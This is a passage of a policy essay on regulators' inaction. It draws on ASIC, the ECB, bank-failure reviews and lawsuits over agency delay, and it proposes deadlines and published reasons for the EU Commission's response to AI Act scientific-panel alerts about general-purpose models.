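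ASIC went to court noticeably more often, and companies contested many of the cases only in part or not at all (Gilbert + Tobin's *ASIC's new credo*). That suggests its evidence was often good enough for court. The presumption did not require staff to sue every time. Of 45 investigations that came out of the inquiry, ASIC closed 20 without further action, according to East & Partners' *Final ASIC Financial Services Royal Commission Case* (2021).

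ASIC's "why not litigate" stance lasted less than three years. On August 26, 2021, the government published a statement of what it expected from ASIC. McInnes, Krechman and colleagues (2021), in *ASIC's new Corporate Plan*, wrote that the regulator's new plan dropped the phrase to fit the government's focus on economic recovery. ASIC promised instead to use its "full suite" of powers in a proportionate way (Uljans and Brooking (2021), in *Why litigate?*). King & Wood Mallesons' *ASIC's new direction* described the old approach as bringing mixed success, needless delay and little benefit for victims. Law firms that defend companies against ASIC are not neutral judges of this, but an ASIC official expressed a similar doubt in Investor Daily's *ASIC pumps the brakes on 'why not litigate'*, saying that ASIC can never investigate everything and that no mantra captures the judgement involved.

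ASIC continued to sue. In the last quarter of 2021 it began six cases against Westpac, one of the country's largest banks (ASIC 2022). But the number of lawsuits doesn't show whether banks behaved better under either approach. The episode is better evidence of how fragile a presumption is when a regulator adopts it only as policy, since ending this one required no change in the law.

### Dates and daily penalties at the European Central Bank

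The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises more than 100 of the euro area's largest banks. It published an outside review by four experienced supervisors, *Assessment of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process* (Dahlgren, Himino and colleagues, 2023). The reviewers found that banks faced no automatic consequences for fixing a problem late or badly. Many of the ECB's demands had no timeline or measurable goal, and most concerned low-risk findings, so banks often didn't know which to tackle first. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also had many findings and no clear rule for what came next.

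The reviewers recommended that the ECB set a deadline for each demand and a consequence for missing it, such as limits on the bank's business or on pay. The ECB would start with a non-binding request, then issue a binding one, and then move to enforcement and sanctions. Its reforms since then include using these steps faster, according to Deloitte's *Snakes and (escalation) ladders*.

One of the sanctions is a periodic penalty payment, which grows every day until the bank complies or six months have passed. The maximum is 5 percent of the bank's average daily turnover for each day of delay. A bank that turns over €10 million a day could owe up to €500,000 a day, or about €90 million in six months. The ECB (2025) says the penalty is particularly useful against banks that withhold information or miss a deadline for fixing their risk controls. A bank can appeal to the EU's courts, which may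 change the amount.

For years, the threat of penalties seems to have been enough to make banks comply. Before the first penalty, PwC's *ECB takes a stand against climate risk laggards* noted that every bank the ECB had threatened had complied in time. In November 2025 the ECB announced its first climate-related penalty, €187,650, against the Spanish bank ABANCA. The bank had missed a four-month deadline for assessing which climate risks mattered to it (Mondaq's *ECB climate-related enforcement*).

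To impose such a penalty, supervisors only have to prove that the bank missed a deadline. They don't have to prove that the bank is likely to suffer harm, which American supervisors spend months gathering evidence to show. But a bank can meet the deadline with poor work. A small fine for a missing assessment is also weak evidence that the ECB would act as firmly against a profitable bank whose risks are open to argument.

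### Supervisors further from the bank

Like American state examiners, national officials in Europe may be more affected by the harm that restricting a local bank causes. The ECB took over supervision of the largest banks in November 2014 while national authorities kept the smaller ones, so economists can compare the two. *Supranational Supervision* (2022), by Haselmann, Singla and Vig, compares banks that lend to the same company and finds that those under the ECB had to hold more capital against that borrower than those under a national supervisor. National supervisors had also been more lenient with larger banks, a bias that the ECB removed.

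The reason may be staffing rather than distance. Altavilla, Boucinha, Peydró and colleagues (2020), who used loan records from 15 European credit registers, also found that banks changed their lending under ECB supervision, lending less to very risky firms and more to firms that paid on time. They attributed this to the number and quality of the ECB's staff, not to different incentives.

Centralizing supervision also had drawbacks. Haselmann and colleagues found that banks' risk models became less informative under the ECB and that some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks. Companies that depended on the more strictly supervised banks invested less and employed fewer people. A distant supervisor may also cause delays if the local one still has to agree, as happened between San Francisco and Washington in 2022.

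### Reviews after a bank fails

Since 1991, American law has required an inspector general to investigate any bank failure that costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum, now more than $50 million. The inspector general has about six months to explain why the bank's problems led to the loss and recommend ways to prevent another. The agency that supervised the bank cannot cancel the review, so its officials know in advance that someone outside their chain of command will read their files if a failure is that costly.

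The crisis after 2007 led to more than 100 of these reviews. The inspectors general found that examiners had often spotted problems but had not consistently acted on them, and later inspectors general found something similar at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Three decades of mandatory reviews had not ended this pattern of inaction, though it might have been worse without them.

Reviewers also cannot make an agency take their advice. GAO made five recommendations in its November 2024 review of how supervisors escalate concerns, and according to GAO, agencies had carried out two of them by March 2026. Some FDIC examiners had complained that managers changed their conclusions without consulting them, and the agency now has procedures to prevent that, as well as a system for tracking its recommendations to banks. But it rejected a proposal to rotate the officials who oversee each large bank, and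 the two recommendations the Federal Reserve received remain open.

Another weakness is that the law requires a review only after supervisors miss a risk. No inspector general has to investigate when supervisors needlessly stop a sound bank from lending, so the reviews push officials toward strictness whether or not they were too lenient. Reviewing a random sample of decisions each year, including decisions to do nothing, would reduce that bias.

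### Duties to reply, and lawsuits over silence

Some laws let officials refuse to act as long as they explain themselves. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors dangers to the EU's financial system, cannot give orders, but a government or supervisor that receives one of its recommendations must act or justify its inaction. Under the American Dodd-Frank Act, if the Financial Stability Oversight Council recommends stricter standards for an activity, the responsible regulator has 90 days to impose them or explain in writing why not. The Council has used that procedure only once, in 2012, so the duty to reply has hardly mattered.

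Anyone may petition the EPA to regulate a chemical under the toxic substances law. The agency has 90 days to respond. If it refuses, it must publish its reasons, and the petitioner can then sue. Campaigners petitioned in 2016 for an end to fluoride in drinking water. The EPA refused in early 2017, and the campaigners won in a district court in 2024. By June 2026 an appeals court had sent the case back, Beveridge & Diamond reported. The agency was also overdue in answering a petition about chemicals in laundry detergent.

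Suing over inaction is harder when there is no duty to respond. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a case against an EU institution that fails to act, but the claimant must first call on the institution to act and give it two months to state its position. The claimant must also show that the institution had a duty to act, and a rule that it "may" act does not create one. In 1989 the Court of Justice dismissed a banana trader's attempt to make the Commission pursue France, because the Commission had discretion over whether to bring such cases. An institution can also defeat the claim by replying, even with a refusal. A private claimant can generally complain only about an institution's failure to address a decision to it, which excludes most people whom a missed risk would hurt.

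Sweden won a case of this kind in 2015 because the law required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals and set a deadline of December 13, 2013, which the Commission missed. It adopted the criteria in 2017, almost two years after losing the case.

American courts offer a similar remedy. They can order an agency to act but cannot tell it what to decide, so in practice a successful claimant gets a new deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* (2013). If Congress sets no date, the agency only has to act "within a reasonable time" (Congressional Research Service, *Agency Delay*). Suits over unreasonable delay are very difficult to win without a specific statutory deadline, according to Open Casebook.

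Claimants must also show standing, which means a personal injury that the court could remedy. In November 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed every challenge to the EPA's 2024 asbestos ban because none of the challengers had standing (*Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, opinion by Engelhardt, 2026). Industry groups had called the ban too strict, while a union and health experts had called it too weak.

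A right to complain is more useful when it includes a right to an answer. If a company tells the European Commission that a rival has broken competition law, the Commission may decline to investigate. But it must give its reasons and consider the company's response, and a court can check whether it examined the facts carefully. The AI Act gives companies that build on a general-purpose model a right to complain about its developer, but no comparable right to a reasoned answer.

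### Cheap first steps

Officials need little evidence to justify requesting documents, because a request does little harm if they are wrong. The documents may also provide the evidence for a stronger measure, or show that none is needed.

The AI Act has a sequence of steps that starts with information requests and ends with fines and removal from the market. The risk is that officials stop at the first step because it takes little effort, as the Federal Reserve did with its findings. Uuk reports that the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in 2026 asked for the full sequence to follow the Commission's information requests.

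The Commission could commit to deciding by a set date whether to take each step, as the ECB's reviewers recommended for banks. Promising to take every step regardless of the results would be a mistake, because an evaluation might show that a model is safe.

### A required answer to the qualified alert

The scientific panel's qualified alert would be a good place to try several of these devices. Under Article 90, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the panel must give facts and reasons for its alert, but the Commission "may" use its powers in response and does not have to. Within two weeks, the AI Office can close the alert without giving reasons or open an inquiry that has no end date.

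A minimal change would keep the word "may" and add three requirements:

- Within 90 days of a complete alert, the Commission must designate the model, decline to, or take one extension of up to 90 days. To take the extension, it must name the information it is waiting for.
- If it declines, it must publish its reasons within a month, leaving out business secrets and anything that would help an attacker.
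- The commissioners themselves must vote on a refusal, and the public minutes must give the count.

With the vote, a refusal would require a Commission decision, as a designation already does, and a case could no longer end because nobody put it on an agenda. The Commission could probably adopt the first two requirements by amending its own regulation on the panel, without a change to the Act. It could repeal them just as easily, as ASIC did with its presumption.

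Suppose 33 of the panel's 60 members vote for an alert about Heron, the invented model below the compute threshold, and the AI Office receives the complete alert on March 1. Today the office could close the alert by March 15 without a public explanation. Under the new rules the commissioners would have to answer by May 30, or by August 28 if they extended the deadline to wait for the company's internal test results. If they declined on the grounds that Heron's developer had trained it on questions like those in the public tests, other researchers could check that claim. Critics could also respond if the stated reason was that Heron has few parameters, by pointing out that the Act's criteria include test results and the number of business users, and that Heron does well on both.

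Publishing refusals could substantially change officials' incentives. In the earlier example, officials should designate a model that is more than about 1 percent likely to be dangerous, but those who felt only a tenth of the harm from a missed risk waited until the likelihood reached 9 percent. If a published refusal made them feel three-tenths of that harm, they would act at about 3 percent.

But the change would have no effect until the panel sent an alert. With a 70 percent chance at each of four steps, Heron had a 24 percent chance of designation. If the new rules raised the chance at each of the Commission's two steps to 85 percent, the overall chance would rise to 35 percent. Even if the Commission accepted every alert, the overall chance would be only 49 percent, because a panel member would still have to take up the case and win a majority, each with a 70 percent chance.

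The deadline would also make Article 265 more useful, because a member state could sue if the Commission missed it, as Sweden did over hormone-disrupting chemicals. The suit could force the Commission to give an answer, but not to make a designation.

### Objections to the change

Alerts could take up too much of the AI Office's time, because its safety unit has only about 40 people. If each answer took one person ten weeks, 50 alerts a year would use more than a quarter of the unit's working time, and tired officials might start refusing them routinely. But the majority vote makes that many alerts unlikely, and the panel had probably sent none by late November 2026. If the number did grow, the Commission could answer alerts about similar models together.

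Officials might also designate models just to protect themselves. If a model causes harm after a public refusal, everyone can see who made the mistake, but few people will notice a needless designation. Officials who felt all of the harm from a missed risk but only a tenth of the harm from a needless designation would act at a threshold of 0.1 percent, far below the right one. The developer's rights to go to court and to ask for a reassessment after six months limit this danger. The Commission should also have to publish equally full reasons when it designates a model, so that weak designations are as easy to criticize as weak refusals.

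Published reasons could reveal how a developer trains or tests its models. The Commission already removes confidential passages from its competition decisions, but companies can argue for months over what to cut. Heavy cuts could also leave reasons that nobody can check. Publicity about an alert might hurt a company whose model turns out to be safe, so the Commission should keep pending alerts confidential. It should also let the developer comment on its reasons before publishing them.

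A fixed date can also force a decision too early. If a decisive test will finish on day 100, it makes no sense to decide on day 90. The extension allows for this, but agencies can abuse extensions. The EPA had until December 2025 to propose a rule on asbestos left over from earlier uses. In April 2026 campaigners sued over the missed deadline, and in June the agency announced that it would use its power to extend deadlines and propose a rule by June 3, 2027. The Commission would have only one extension, so it could not keep postponing, but it might refuse an alert simply because its time had run out.

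No rule can guarantee that the published reasons are the real ones. Officials could paste the same paragraph about competing priorities into every refusal. The law could make that riskier by requiring an outside review whenever a model that the Commission had declined to designate later caused a serious incident. The reviewers could compare the published reasons with what officials had written to each other at the time.
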